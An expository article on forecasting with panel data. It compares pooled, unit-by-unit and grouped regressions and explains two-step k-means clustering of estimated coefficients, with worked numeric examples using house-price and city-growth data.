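# Clustering unit-specific regression coefficients with k-means to find latent groups and improve panel forecasts

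## Panel regressions and the choice between pooling and separate estimation

Panel data record the same variables for many units, such as firms or countries, over several periods. A forecaster who wants a prediction for every unit can fit one regression to all the units together, fit a separate regression to each, or sort the units into a few groups with similar regression coefficients and fit one regression per group. The forecaster often doesn't know the groups beforehand and has to find them in the data. K-means clustering is a common way to do this.

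Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, forecast house price growth in US metropolitan areas. They used Freddie Mac's *House Price Index*, which covers metropolitan areas, states and the nation monthly from January 1975 and is computed from successive sale prices or appraisals of the same property. They converted it to quarterly, inflation-adjusted growth rates for 377 metropolitan areas up to early 2023, and kept the 362 areas that have another area within 100 miles. They forecast each area's growth next quarter from a constant and four growth rates from the latest quarter: the area's own, and the averages for its neighbours, its region and the country. They estimated the coefficients on a 60-quarter window that moved forward one quarter at a time, which gave 128 forecasts per area.

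Separate regressions for the 362 areas have 1,810 coefficients in total, with each area's five estimated from 60 observations. A single regression for the whole panel estimates five coefficients from 21,720 observations, but it assumes that last quarter's growth carries over into this quarter to the same degree in every area.

### The model and its estimators

The linear panel model is

y_it = x_it′b_i + e_it,  i = 1, …, N,  t = 1, …, T.

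The index i stands for the unit and t for the period. The outcome is y_it, and x_it is a column of K regressors, all known before period t. The coefficients of unit i form the column b_i, and e_it is noise with mean zero and variance σ_i². The prime turns a column into a row, so x_it′b_i is the sum of the regressors, each times its coefficient. Usually one regressor is the constant 1, whose coefficient is the intercept; the other coefficients are slopes. If the units fall into groups, G is the number of groups. The house-price regressions have N = 362 units, T = 60 periods and K = 5 regressors.

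Write X_i for the T × K table of unit i's regressors and y_i for the column of its T outcomes. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals smallest. On the data of unit i alone it gives the individual estimator,

b̂_i = (X_i′X_i)⁻¹ X_i′y_i,

and on the data of all units together it gives the pooled estimator,

b̂_pool = (Σ_i X_i′X_i)⁻¹ Σ_i X_i′y_i.

Since X_i′y_i equals X_i′X_i b̂_i, the pooled estimator is a weighted average of the individual ones. Units with larger or more variable regressors get more weight.

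Fixed effects estimation is a partial form of pooling, in which all units share the slopes but each keeps its own intercept. It subtracts each unit's average over time from every variable, pools the deviations to estimate the slopes β̂_FE, and then sets the intercept of unit i to ȳ_i − x̄_i′β̂_FE, where the bars mark the unit's averages. This suits a panel in which cities grow at different average rates but respond alike to recent changes. It has two weaknesses for forecasting. First, Pick and Timmermann (2024) point out in *Panel Data Forecasting* that each intercept still depends on only T observations, so in a short panel it is imprecise however many units there are. Second, if the regression includes the lagged outcome, as the house-price regression does, and the slopes differ across units, the fixed effects estimate of the average slope does not converge to the true value even when N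 and T both grow without limit. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2022), in *Forecasting With Panel Data*, an earlier version of the house-price study, take this result from Pesaran and Smith (1995).

### Forecast error under separate and pooled estimation

The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE: the expected square of the gap between outcome and forecast. Let z_i stand for the regressors of unit i in the forecast period T+1. An estimate b̂ gives the forecast z_i′b̂, and the forecast error is e_i,T+1 − z_i′(b̂ − b_i). If the noise in period T+1 is unrelated to everything before it, the cross-product of the two parts averages to zero, and

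MSFE_i = σ_i² + E{(z_i′(b̂ − b_i))²}.

No estimator can remove σ_i². The excess MSFE, which is the rest of the MSFE, comes from errors in the estimated coefficients, and the choice between pooling and separate estimation affects only this part.

In the simplest setting, which Pesaran and colleagues used in 2022, the noise is uncorrelated across periods and units, and the regressors are unrelated to the noise in any period. Substituting the model into the individual estimator gives

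b̂_i − b_i = (X_i′X_i)⁻¹ X_i′e_i,

where e_i is the column of unit i's noise terms. This error has mean zero and variance σ_i²(X_i′X_i)⁻¹. With Q_i = X_i′X_i/T, the average of the squares and cross-products of the regressors, the result is

excess MSFE of separate estimation = σ_i² z_i′Q_i⁻¹z_i / T.

As T grows, Q_i stabilizes and the term shrinks at rate 1/T. Over the estimation sample, x_it′Q_i⁻¹x_it averages exactly K, so for a forecast period that resembles the past, the excess is about K/T times the noise variance. With five regressors and 60 quarters, that is about 8% of the noise variance. The excess does not depend on how much the units vary, because the coefficients of other units do not enter the formula.

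For pooling the variation between units is what matters. Suppose that b_i = b + η_i, where b is the average coefficient vector and η_i is unit i's deviation from it, with mean zero and covariance matrix Ω, independent of the regressors and the noise. The error of the pooled estimator for unit i then has three parts:

b̂_pool − b_i = −η_i + (Σ_j X_j′X_j)⁻¹ Σ_j X_j′X_j η_j + (Σ_j X_j′X_j)⁻¹ Σ_j X_j′e_j.

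The two sums average deviations and noise over all N units, so their variance falls at least as fast as 1/N. The unit's own deviation stays. Hence

excess MSFE of pooling = z_i′Ωz_i + a term of order 1/N.

This is the variance of the coefficients, weighted by the regressors of the forecast period. A longer sample does not reduce it. It is also an average over possible units, so the pooled forecast is very good for a city with coefficients close to b but can be very poor for one far from b.

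The general pattern does not depend on the convenient assumptions. Pesaran and colleagues later allowed for lagged outcomes and for coefficients correlated with the regressors. The expressions become longer, but the forecast error due to separate estimation still shrinks like 1/T, while the error due to pooling does not vanish even when N and T are both large. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, treat the coefficients as fixed numbers instead of random draws, though they need regressors that are independent of the noise, which rules out lagged outcomes. In their setting, the error of separate estimation has a variance of order 1/T, and the error of pooled estimation combines a squared bias with a variance of order 1/(NT). For large N, the two methods are therefore similarly accurate only if the squared bias is also of order 1/T, which happens when the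 coefficients differ by roughly 1/√T.

### The break-even point

Leaving aside the small term of order 1/N, the two methods forecast unit i equally well when

σ_i² z_i′Q_i⁻¹z_i / T = z_i′Ωz_i.

If the left side is larger, pooling has the lower expected error.

With a single regressor and no intercept, Q_i is the average squared regressor, q, and Ω is a single variance, ω². The forecast-period regressor cancels from both sides, leaving σ²/(qT) = ω². The left side is the squared standard error of a separate estimate, so the forecaster should pool when that standard error exceeds the standard deviation of the true coefficients across units.

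In this example, σ² = 1 and q = 1, the true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.15 (so ω² = 0.0225), and the forecast-period regressor equals 1.

| Periods (T) | Excess MSFE, separate | Excess MSFE, pooled | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0225 | pooled |
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | pooled |
| 44 | 0.0227 | 0.0225 | almost equal |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | separate |

The choice has a modest effect on total MSFE, which includes the noise variance of 1 in every case. Pooling lowers the total by less than 2% at T = 25, from 1.04 to 1.0225, and by 7% at T = 10.

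With more than one coefficient, the regressors no longer cancel, and the better method can change from one forecast to the next. If the example also has an intercept, T is still 25, and the regressor has mean 0 and variance 1 in the sample, the excess MSFE of separate estimation at a regressor value x is (1 + x²)/25. If the intercepts have a variance of 0.05 across units, the slopes again have a variance of 0.0225, and the two are uncorrelated, the excess MSFE of pooling is 0.05 + 0.0225x². Separate estimation is then better at x = 0 (0.04 against 0.05), but pooling is better at x = 2 (0.14 against 0.20). Similarly, pooled forecasts of the house prices had a lower average error than separate forecasts overall, but a higher one when the regressors were near their means.

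Tests of whether all units have equal coefficients are therefore a poor guide to whether to pool. In the example with one regressor, the coefficients differ and a test with enough units would detect it, yet pooling still forecasts better at T = 25. Kutta and colleagues make the same criticism of the standard tests, which detect even minor differences in large panels and so discourage pooling that would have helped.

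The break-even condition depends on the spread of the true coefficients, which is unknown and which the spread of the estimated coefficients overstates. The variance of the individual estimates across units is the true variance plus the estimation variance. In the one-regressor example at T = 25, this is 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25 for the estimates but 0.15 for the true coefficients. Kutta and colleagues correct for the overstatement by subtracting an estimate of the estimation variance twice, once to remove it from the observed variance and once to compare the result with it. In the example, this gives 0.0625 − 2 × 0.04 = −0.0175, which is the excess of pooling minus that of separate estimation.

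They also give a confidence interval for this difference. They simulated 100 units over 20 periods, with a slope of 1 in half of the units and 2 in the rest, and the 95% interval contained the true value in 96.6% of the runs. The interval is less reliable when the noise is correlated over time and the panel has few periods and many units. With 500 units, 15 periods and equal slopes, coverage fell to 87%.

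### Ordinary k-means

K-means is a general method for dividing points into clusters, and it is easiest to picture in a plane. The user supplies N points and chooses the number of clusters, G. The aim is to place G centres so that the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. The standard algorithm begins with G provisional centres, often G of the points picked at random, and then alternates between two steps:

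1. Assign each point to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points now assigned to it.

K-means stops when no point changes cluster. Neither of its two steps can raise the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres. The first step reassigns a point only to a closer centre, and the second moves each centre to the mean of its points, which minimises the sum of squared distances to them. Since there are finitely many ways to divide N points into G clusters, the algorithm must eventually stop.

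The clusters that k-means finds depend on where its centres start. For example, suppose we want to split the points (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2), which are the corners of a wide rectangle, into two clusters. If the centres start at (0, 0) and (6, 2), the algorithm groups the two left-hand points and the two right-hand points. The centres move to (0, 1) and (6, 1), and the sum of squared distances is 4, the lowest possible. If the centres start at (0, 0) and (0, 2), the algorithm groups the two bottom points and the two top points, and the centres move to (3, 0) and (3, 2). Each point is then at a squared distance of 9 from its own centre and 13 from the other, so the algorithm stops with a sum of 36, nine times the minimum.

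Such a stopping point is a local minimum, meaning that neither step can improve the division even though a better one exists. Finding the best division with certainty is computationally hard in general, so researchers usually run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest sum.

The points can also be regression coefficients. A city with an intercept and a slope is a point in a plane, and cities whose points lie close together are candidates for a common regression. Grouping them is a compromise between pooling and separate estimation. Pooling the data of many units within each group reduces estimation error and leaves only the differences within groups unmodelled.

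## What it means for units to share coefficients in latent groups

The latent group model keeps the linear regression y_it = x_it′b_i + e_it and adds one restriction on the coefficients:

b_i = θ_g for every unit i with g_i = g,  where g_i is one of 1, …, G.

The membership g_i is the label of unit i's group. The group mean θ_g, also called the group's centre, is the column of K coefficients that all members of group g share. Every unit belongs to exactly one group, and the number of groups, G, is finite and stays the same as the panel grows. The forecaster observes neither the memberships nor the group means.

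With G = 1, the model reduces to full pooling. Lin and Ng (2009) note in *Estimation of Panel Data Models with Parameter Heterogeneity* that N groups of one unit each amount to complete heterogeneity. Four groups would give the house-price panel 20 coefficients and 362 group labels, instead of the 1,810 coefficients needed to give each unit its own.

Units in the same group have exactly the same coefficients, so two cities in a group respond identically to last quarter's growth, though their noise may have different variances. Many applications, including Lin and Ng's, group only the slopes and give each unit its own intercept, so cities with different average growth rates can still share a group.

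The model also fixes each unit's membership over time, so it cannot represent a city that behaves like one group until 2008 and like another afterwards. *Panel Data Models with Time-Varying Latent Group Structures* (2023) relaxes this restriction. The restriction matters particularly to forecasters, because they estimate membership from past data and apply it to the next period.

### Group separation and group size

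Theorems about estimators of this model usually need two further conditions. In the version of Su, Shi and Phillips (2015), in *Identifying Latent Structures in Panel Data*, they are

‖θ_g − θ_h‖ ≥ c > 0 for all g ≠ h,  and  N_g/N → π_g > 0 for every g.

The double bars stand for the distance between two coefficient vectors, N_g is the number of units in group g, and c is a constant that does not depend on N or T.

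The condition on distances, called group separation, rules out two groups with the same mean, so it fails whenever the forecaster specifies more groups than exist. Akgün and Okui (2026), in *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation*, simulated a panel in which every unit had a slope of zero. With the number of groups set to two, the estimator produced two clearly different regression lines. Bonhomme and Manresa (2012), in *Grouped Patterns of Heterogeneity in Panel Data*, calculated the size of this artefact for intercepts. If all units have the same intercept and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the two estimated intercepts converge, as N grows, to σ√(2/(πT)) above and below the true one. With σ = 1 and T = 25, they are 0.32 apart.

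Separation also rules out differences that shrink towards zero as the panel gets longer. The standard error of an individual estimate falls like 1/√T, so a fixed gap c eventually becomes many times larger than the noise. Coefficients that differ by only about 1/√T don't meet the condition, and in these cases Kutta and colleagues found pooling and separate estimation similarly accurate. Lin and Ng's theory allows the gap to shrink with T, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√T.

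Units can't be sorted into groups reliably if the groups' different coefficients give nearly the same fitted values. Suppose two groups of cities differ only in their response to interest rates, and rates hardly moved during the sample. Even if the groups' mean coefficients are far apart, we can't tell from the data which group each city belongs to. Cytrynbaum (2020), in *Blocked Clusterwise Regression*, therefore requires the average over time of (x_it′(θ_g − θ_h))², the squared difference between the fitted values under groups g and h, to stay above a positive bound for every unit.

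The condition on shares rules out groups that stay small as the panel grows, such as three resort towns in a panel that expands from 300 cities to 3,000. It ensures that the number of units averaged in each group mean keeps rising. Both conditions describe a hypothetical sequence of growing panels, so a single data set can't show whether they hold. For example, a group of four areas makes up 1.1% of the house-price panel, but the data don't show whether a panel twice as large would contain four such areas or eight.

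### Arbitrary labels

The group labels 1 to G are arbitrary. If we swap labels 1 and 2 along with their group means, every unit keeps the same coefficients and every forecast stays the same. The same is true of all G! ways to number the groups, so we cannot use the data to choose among them. We can still use the data to tell whether two units belong to the same group, because this does not depend on the numbering.

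Group numbers are arbitrary, so counting misclassified units in a simulation requires matching the estimated labels to the true ones. Bonhomme and Manresa counted the errors under every relabelling and kept the lowest count. With ten groups there are 3,628,800 relabellings, so they tried 100,000 random ones. A forecaster who re-estimates the groups each quarter has a similar problem, because group 2 in one quarter may become group 3 in the next even if no city has changed groups.

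### Related models

The forecast-error formulas for pooling used random coefficients, b_i = b + η_i. If the deviations η_i follow a continuous distribution, no two units have exactly the same coefficients. One cannot tell this case from latent groups by the average error of pooled forecasts. For example, two equally large groups with slopes 0.15 above and 0.15 below the average have a slope variance of 0.0225 across units, as in the earlier one-regressor example, and pooling them raises the MSFE by the same 0.0225. Using the correct memberships and group means would remove this excess error entirely if there are two true groups, but any fixed number of groups would leave some of it if the coefficients vary continuously.

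Forecasters can also group units by an observed trait, such as region for house prices. Economists often split countries by OECD membership or firms by capital intensity. Group membership is then known, so only the group coefficients need to be estimated. This works well if units grouped by the trait have similar coefficients. Lin and Ng object that several traits often suggest equally sensible splits, none of which is necessarily the best statistically. Bonhomme and Manresa describe a way to estimate the groups while using a penalty term to include prior information about which units belong together.

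Finite mixture models also have G coefficient vectors, but they treat membership as a random draw. A unit belongs to group g with probability w_g, which may depend on observed characteristics. The forecaster usually assumes a distribution for the noise, maximises the likelihood, and computes each unit's probability of belonging to each group, perhaps 70% for one and 30% for another. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) uses this approach to study how production technology differs among Chilean manufacturing plants.

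In the latent group model, each unit's membership g_i is an unknown constant, and the estimator returns a single label that does not show how uncertain the assignment of a borderline unit is. However, the model does not restrict how memberships relate to the regressors, whereas mixture models are sensitive to misspecified membership probabilities, as *Unsupervised Learning in a General Semiparametric Clusterwise Index Distribution Model* (2025) warns. Bonhomme and Manresa show that their grouped estimator also maximises the likelihood of a normal mixture in which every unit has its own unrestricted membership probabilities.

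That estimator belongs to a model called grouped fixed effects,

y_it = x_it′β + α_gt + e_it for units in group g.

In this model, all units share the slopes β, and the members of a group share an intercept α_gt that can change freely from period to period. Bonhomme and Manresa used the model to study income and democracy in 90 countries over seven five-year periods. About two thirds of the countries followed stable paths, and the rest had a clear upward trend. To forecast with this model, the forecaster has to predict the intercept for period T+1 separately, because the sample contains no estimate of it. Constant group-specific coefficients θ_g avoid this problem because they carry over to the next period unchanged.

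### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose the true slopes are spread evenly along a line. No two units share a slope, so the definition holds only if each of the N units is its own group. Separation then fails because neighbouring slopes get closer together as units are added. K-means will still divide the line into as many segments as the forecaster requests. If the slopes have a variance of 0.0225 and the forecaster could observe them without error, G equal segments would leave a variance of 0.0225/G² within the groups: 0.0056 with two groups, 0.0025 with three and 0.0009 with five. A few groups can account for most of the variation in slopes even when no two units share one.

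Another difficulty arises when units group differently on different regressors. Cytrynbaum's main example is a production function that relates a firm's output to labour, capital, materials and electricity. If the coefficient on each input can be low, medium or high, there are only 12 distinct numbers to estimate, but they combine into 3⁴ = 81 coefficient vectors. The latent group model is still correct with G = 81, but in a panel of 200 firms it leaves two or three firms per group. It also estimates each labour coefficient separately in 27 groups that differ only in their other coefficients.

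Cytrynbaum's solution, blocked clusterwise regression, splits the regressors into B blocks and gives each unit a separate label for each block:

b_i = (θ_1(g_i1), …, θ_B(g_iB)).

This is the ordinary latent group model when there is only one block. In the production example, four blocks give each firm four labels and reduce the number of coefficients from 324 to 12. The estimate of the high labour coefficient now uses data from every firm that has it, whatever the firm's other labels. The forecaster has to estimate the coefficients jointly, because separate regressions for each group would not use this shared information. The forecaster must also choose the blocks in advance. The approach suits panels in which responses to different regressors have different causes. For example, Cytrynbaum expects that the exchange rates of Venezuela and China might both react strongly to the oil price but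 react very differently to the US discount rate.

A group of one unit satisfies the definition but violates the condition on shares, since its share, 1/N, goes to zero as N grows. The group mean is the unit's own estimate, so grouping makes it no more precise than separate estimation. K-means on estimated coefficients can also create such a group by accident, when noise pushes one unit's estimate far from the rest.

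### Real types or an approximation

How much these cases matter depends on what the groups are for. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist aims of clustering, which are to discover a structure in the world, from constructive aims, which are to divide the data usefully whether or not the groups differ in any essential way. He adds that data alone cannot reveal the real structure, because researchers first have to decide what would count as real.

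Economic theory sometimes gives reasons to expect real types. Su and colleagues mention convergence clubs, which are sets of countries with a common growth process, and markets in which firms' entry decisions have several possible equilibria. Markets that settle on the same equilibrium would share parameters. If the groups are real types, the estimator should find the correct G and put each unit in its true group, which requires separation between the groups. Misclassifying a unit is then an error even when it barely affects the forecasts.

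The evidence for real types can depend on which regressors the model includes. Florens and Simoni (2025), in *Panel data models with randomly generated groups*, analysed income and democracy with a mixture model in which countries differ in their noise variance and in an intercept that is constant over time. They found one group at first, but four after adding further control variables. This doesn't directly contradict Bonhomme and Manresa, whose intercepts vary over time, but it shows that estimated groups are specific to the regression used to find them.

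Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2021), in *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, developed a theory in which groups approximate continuous differences between units. They assume that units differ in a hidden trait of dimension d, which can be smaller than the number of coefficients. For example, if all five house-price coefficients depended only on how easily a city can build new homes, d would be 1. Their method computes a few statistics for each unit, applies k-means to them, and then estimates the model with group-specific parameters. The statistics must be informative enough that, in a long panel, units with different traits have different values.

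The average squared error of the k-means centres, as estimates of what each unit's statistics would be in an infinitely long panel, then has two parts:

a term of order 1/T + a term of order G^(−2/d).

The part that depends on T comes from noise in the statistics. The approximation error is the part that depends on G, and it disappears only if the number of groups grows with the sample. For d = 1 it falls like 1/G², as in the example of slopes along a line, and about √T groups are enough to reduce it to the order of the noise. For d = 2, about T groups are needed. With five unrelated coefficients and 60 quarters, the required number of groups, about T^(d/2), is far larger than the 362 areas, so reaching this accuracy would leave almost no grouping.

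Bonhomme and colleagues set G to the smallest number of groups for which the average squared distance between the statistics and their centres is no larger than the estimated noise variance of the statistics, or a chosen fraction of it. Longer panels justify finer groups because smaller differences between units can be detected. In the one-regressor example, suppose the true slopes are normally distributed and the statistics are the individual estimates. At T = 25 the estimates have a variance of 0.0625, of which 0.04 is noise. The best division into two groups leaves an average squared distance of 0.023, so two groups suffice. At T = 100 the noise variance is only 0.01. Two groups leave 0.012 and three leave 0.006, so three are needed.

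Under this reading, units have no true group labels, and two units on either side of a boundary may be almost identical. The estimator only has to keep the differences within groups small relative to the noise. But the classification is still noisy. Parameters common to all units keep a bias of order 1/T, and if units are grouped on their individual estimates and G is large enough, this bias matches that of ordinary fixed effects. *Inference after discretizing time-varying unobserved heterogeneity* (2024) extends the approach by grouping time periods as well as units.

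The group mean also needs a definition that works without true groups. Akgün and Okui define it for any given division of the units as the average of the members' true coefficients,

θ_g = (1/N_g) Σ b_i, summed over the units in group g.

When k-means groups the individual estimates, the target for each group is the unweighted average of its units' coefficient vectors. If the estimator instead minimises the squared residuals of the regressions, the target is a weighted average in which unit i has weight X_i′X_i. When true groups exist and units are assigned to them correctly, both averages equal the group's common coefficient vector.

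### From clusterwise regression to panels

Grouped regressions predate their use in panels. Quandt worked on switching regression in 1972 and Charles on clusterwise regression in 1977. In 1979 Späth published an algorithm, similar to k-means, that divides observations into a given number of clusters and fits a regression to each to minimize the total squared error. Späth designed it for a single cross-section, in which each unit appears once. One observation is weak evidence of which group a unit belongs to, since a point can lie close to several regression lines at once. A panel has T observations per unit, and a unit that stays close to one line for many periods is much easier to assign to a group.

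Econometricians took up the idea in the 2000s. In 2005, Sun proposed a finite mixture model for panels, and Buchinsky and colleagues used k-means to group individuals before estimating their model. In a 2012 article, Lin and Ng developed two methods for panels with group-specific slopes. One adapts k-means to reassign units according to their squared residuals. The other estimates each unit's slope separately and splits the units at a threshold in the standardised estimates. Akgün and Okui trace today's two main estimators to this work: joint estimation of groups and coefficients, and clustering of individual estimates.

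Lin and Ng did not derive the large-sample distribution of their k-means estimator. In 2015, Bonhomme and Manresa derived a large-sample distribution for grouped fixed effects. They proved that if the groups are well separated and the panel is long enough relative to its number of units, estimating the memberships does not affect the large-sample distribution of the other estimates. Su and colleagues obtained a similar result for group-specific slopes, using a different method that adds a penalty to pull each unit's coefficients towards one of the group means.

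## Two-step k-means on estimated coefficients

Two-step k-means treats each unit's estimated coefficients as a point and sorts the points into clusters. Akgün and Okui note that it is popular in empirical work and easy to run, because most statistical software already includes least squares and k-means. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a separate least-squares regression for each unit. This gives N coefficient vectors b̂_1, …, b̂_N, each with K entries.
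2. Choose the number of groups, G, and run k-means on the N vectors.
3. Repeat step 2 from many random starting centres, and keep the division with the smallest sum of squared distances.
4. Forecast each unit with its group's mean instead of its own estimate. If k-means puts unit i in group g, the forecast is z_i′θ̂_g.

The random starts take little compute because k-means uses only the estimated coefficients. In the house-price panel, it would work with 362 points instead of 21,720 observations.

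To group units by their slopes alone, the forecaster runs k-means on the estimated slopes. The forecaster then sets each unit's intercept as in fixed effects estimation, using the group's slopes instead of the pooled ones, so the forecast still reflects the unit's own average growth.

### The objective and the group means

Two-step k-means chooses the memberships and group means that minimise

Σ_i ‖b̂_i − θ_{g_i}‖².

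For given memberships, θ_g appears only in the terms for the members of group g. Setting the derivative with respect to θ_g to zero gives Σ(b̂_i − θ_g) = 0, summed over those members, and therefore

θ̂_g = (1/N_g) Σ b̂_i, summed over the units in group g.

The group mean is the simple average of its members' estimates. This is the mean group estimator from econometrics, applied within each group instead of over the whole panel. If the members share the same coefficients and their noise is uncorrelated, the average has error variance (1/N_g²) Σ σ_i²(X_i′X_i)⁻¹. With ten equally precise members, this is a tenth of the variance of one member's estimate.

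The forecaster can also keep the memberships from k-means and run one pooled regression inside each group:

θ̂_g,pool = (Σ X_i′X_i)⁻¹ Σ X_i′X_i b̂_i, again summed over the units in group g.

The pooled estimate equals the simple average of the members' coefficients if X_i′X_i is the same for every member. If X_i′X_i differs but the members share their coefficients and noise variance, the pooled estimate is more precise. For example, a group might have three units with one regressor, a noise variance of 1, and squared regressors that sum to 40, 40 and 120. The simple average of the slopes then has a variance of (1/40 + 1/40 + 1/120)/9 = 0.0065, and the pooled slope has a variance of 1/200 = 0.0050.

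When the true coefficients differ within a group, the simple average is safer because it weights every unit equally. If the model includes lagged outcomes, pooling within such a group also has the problem that Pesaran and Smith found for whole panels.

### A worked example with six cities

Suppose we forecast growth in six cities from last quarter's growth, without an intercept. The true slope is 0.2 in cities A, B and C and 0.7 in D, E and F. The noise variance is 1, and each city has 40 periods in which the squared regressors sum to 40, so each estimated slope has a standard error of 1/√40 = 0.16. The estimates are:

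| City | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Estimated slope | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

We ask for two groups and place the initial centres at the estimates for A and B, which is a poor choice because both cities belong to the same group. The table shows each round of the algorithm.

| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | New centres | Sum of squared distances |
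|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E, F | 0.10 and 0.52 | 0.241 |
| 2 | A, B | C, D, E, F | 0.17 and 0.59 | 0.153 |
| 3 | A, B, C | D, E, F | 0.22 and 0.68 | 0.070 |

In round 2, city C is 0.22 from the first centre and 0.20 from the second, so it stays in group 2. City B's move then shifts both centres upwards, and in round 3 C is closer to the first centre, so it moves to group 1. A fourth round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops, in this case at the best possible division.

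Suppose city D grew by 2% last quarter. Its true slope gives a forecast of 1.40%. The pooled slope is the average of all six estimates because the cities' regressors have the same sum of squares.

| Method | Slope for D | Forecast | Squared distance from 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.102 |
| Pooled | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.250 |
| Grouped | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.002 |

Grouping does well here because k-means puts D in the right group. If noise had lowered D's estimate to 0.40, the best division would put D with A, B and C, with a group mean of 0.265. The grouped forecast for D would then be 0.53%, and its squared distance from 1.40 would be 0.76, compared with 0.36 for the individual forecast and 0.30 for the pooled one. Grouping can therefore forecast a misclassified unit less accurately than either individual or pooled estimation.

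### Units of measurement

Changing the units of a regressor doesn't affect least-squares forecasts, but it can change the clusters. Suppose four cities have the following coefficients on last quarter's growth and on the interest rate in percentage points: (0.2, −0.01), (0.2, −0.02), (0.7, −0.01) and (0.7, −0.02). K-means with two groups separates them by their response to growth. If we record an interest rate of 5% as 0.05 instead of 5, the second coefficients become −1 and −2. These differ by 1, twice the gap in the growth coefficients, so k-means now separates the cities by their response to interest rates.

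An easy remedy is to divide each coefficient by its standard deviation across units. The clustering then no longer depends on the units of measurement, but a coefficient that varies only because of estimation error counts as much as one that distinguishes the groups. Tarpey (2011), in *Linear Transformations and the k-Means Clustering Algorithm*, describes the best transformation as one that stretches the data in the direction in which the clusters differ, but a forecaster who is still looking for the groups doesn't know that direction.

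Another remedy is to measure distance by fitted values. Let Q be the average of the matrices Q_i = X_i′X_i/T over all units. For regressors with these average squares and cross-products, the mean squared difference between the fitted values under b̂_i and under θ_g is

(b̂_i − θ_g)′Q(b̂_i − θ_g).

If we factor Q as C′C, this distance is the ordinary squared distance between Cb̂_i and Cθ_g. The forecaster can therefore multiply every coefficient vector by C and run standard k-means on the results. Tarpey does the same to cluster curves. Suppose that in the example growth has a standard deviation of 1, the interest rate has one of 2 percentage points, and the two are uncorrelated with mean zero. The gap in the growth coefficients then produces a root-mean-square change of 0.5 in fitted values, and the gap in the interest-rate coefficients produces one of only 0.02. K-means therefore separates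 the cities by their response to growth, whichever units we choose. This distance also suits forecasting, because two coefficient vectors that give similar fitted values will usually give similar forecasts.

### Unequal precision

Ordinary k-means gives a city with 20 quarters of volatile data the same influence on its group mean as a city with 60 quarters of stable data. Kumar, Patel and Orlin (2002), in *Clustering Data with Measurement Errors*, warn that k-means can produce unintuitive clusters when its inputs contain measurement error. Estimated regression coefficients always contain error, as Zhang and Di (2020) point out in *Model-Based Clustering with Measurement or Estimation Errors*.

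Precision can also differ between the coefficients of a single unit. Suppose the group means are (0.2, 0) and (0.7, 1), and a unit has the estimate (0.25, 0.9) with standard errors of 0.1 and 1. Its squared distance is 0.81 from the first mean and 0.21 from the second, so k-means puts it in the second group. But the second estimate is so imprecise that it provides almost no information about membership, while the first is 4.5 standard errors from 0.7. If we divide each difference by its standard error before squaring, the squared distances become 1.1 and 20.3, and the unit goes to the first group.

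Akgün and Okui give the general form of this correction. The forecaster minimises

Σ_i (b̂_i − θ_{g_i})′Φ_i(b̂_i − θ_{g_i}),

where Φ_i is a weight matrix for unit i. The algorithm assigns each unit to the group mean with the smallest weighted distance and then updates the means to

θ̂_g = (Σ Φ_i)⁻¹ Σ Φ_i b̂_i.

Ordinary two-step k-means sets Φ_i to the identity matrix. When precision varies, the natural choice is the inverse of the estimation variance, Φ_i = X_i′X_i/σ_i². Leaving out σ_i² gives Φ_i = X_i′X_i, which reproduces the joint estimation of groups and coefficients. With only one coefficient, the weight scales a unit's distances to all centres equally, so it affects the centres but doesn't change the unit's assignment when the centres are held fixed.

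In practice the forecaster has to estimate σ_i², and a short sample gives a poor estimate. With normal noise, 20 periods and five coefficients, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of about 37% of the true value. A unit that happens to have small residuals then gets too much weight. Lin and Ng therefore prefer to leave out the variance weights if there is reason to believe all units are equally noisy.

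Running k-means on estimates divided by their own standard errors mixes up the size of a coefficient with its precision. Suppose two units have slopes of 0.2 and two have slopes of 0.7. The standard error is 0.05 for one of the units with the higher slope and 0.25 for the other three. Ignoring noise, their deviations from the average slope of 0.45, divided by the standard errors, are −1, −1, 1 and 5. K-means with two groups puts the precisely estimated unit in its own group and the other three together. The weighted objective avoids this because it standardises the difference between an estimate and a group mean, so units with the same coefficients remain close to the same mean.

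*Group structure estimation for panel data* (Yu, Gu and Volgushev, 2022) compares units in pairs. It divides the difference b̂_i − b̂_j by the square root of its estimated variance matrix and takes the largest entry in absolute value, V_ij, as the dissimilarity of the two units. Each pair has its own weights, so these dissimilarities aren't distances between points in an ordinary space, and plain k-means can't use them.

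Yu and colleagues solve this with spectral clustering, which converts each dissimilarity into a similarity, e^(−V_ij). When T is large, this similarity is near zero for units in different groups, so the table of similarities, sorted by group, is close to G separate blocks. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from this table show which units belong to which block, and k-means on those eigenvectors gives the groups. Yu and colleagues also tried k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but accepts any dissimilarity and uses an actual unit as the centre of each cluster. It was less accurate in all their preliminary simulations.

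In one of their simulations, with a logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome, ignoring the variances reduced the probability of recovering every unit's group from 70% to 2%. The loss could be much smaller in a linear panel, but this single nonlinear design shows that unweighted distances can fail badly when some coefficients are much noisier than others. The method also works without the original data. Yu and colleagues used published estimates and measures of their uncertainty to group American commuting zones by intergenerational income mobility.

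### Short samples and lagged outcomes

The first step of two-step k-means fails if a unit has fewer periods than coefficients, because X_i′X_i then has no inverse and many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. Even in a long sample, it fails if the regression includes an intercept and one of the unit's regressors never changes. If a unit has only slightly more periods than coefficients, the estimates exist but are often too noisy to cluster.

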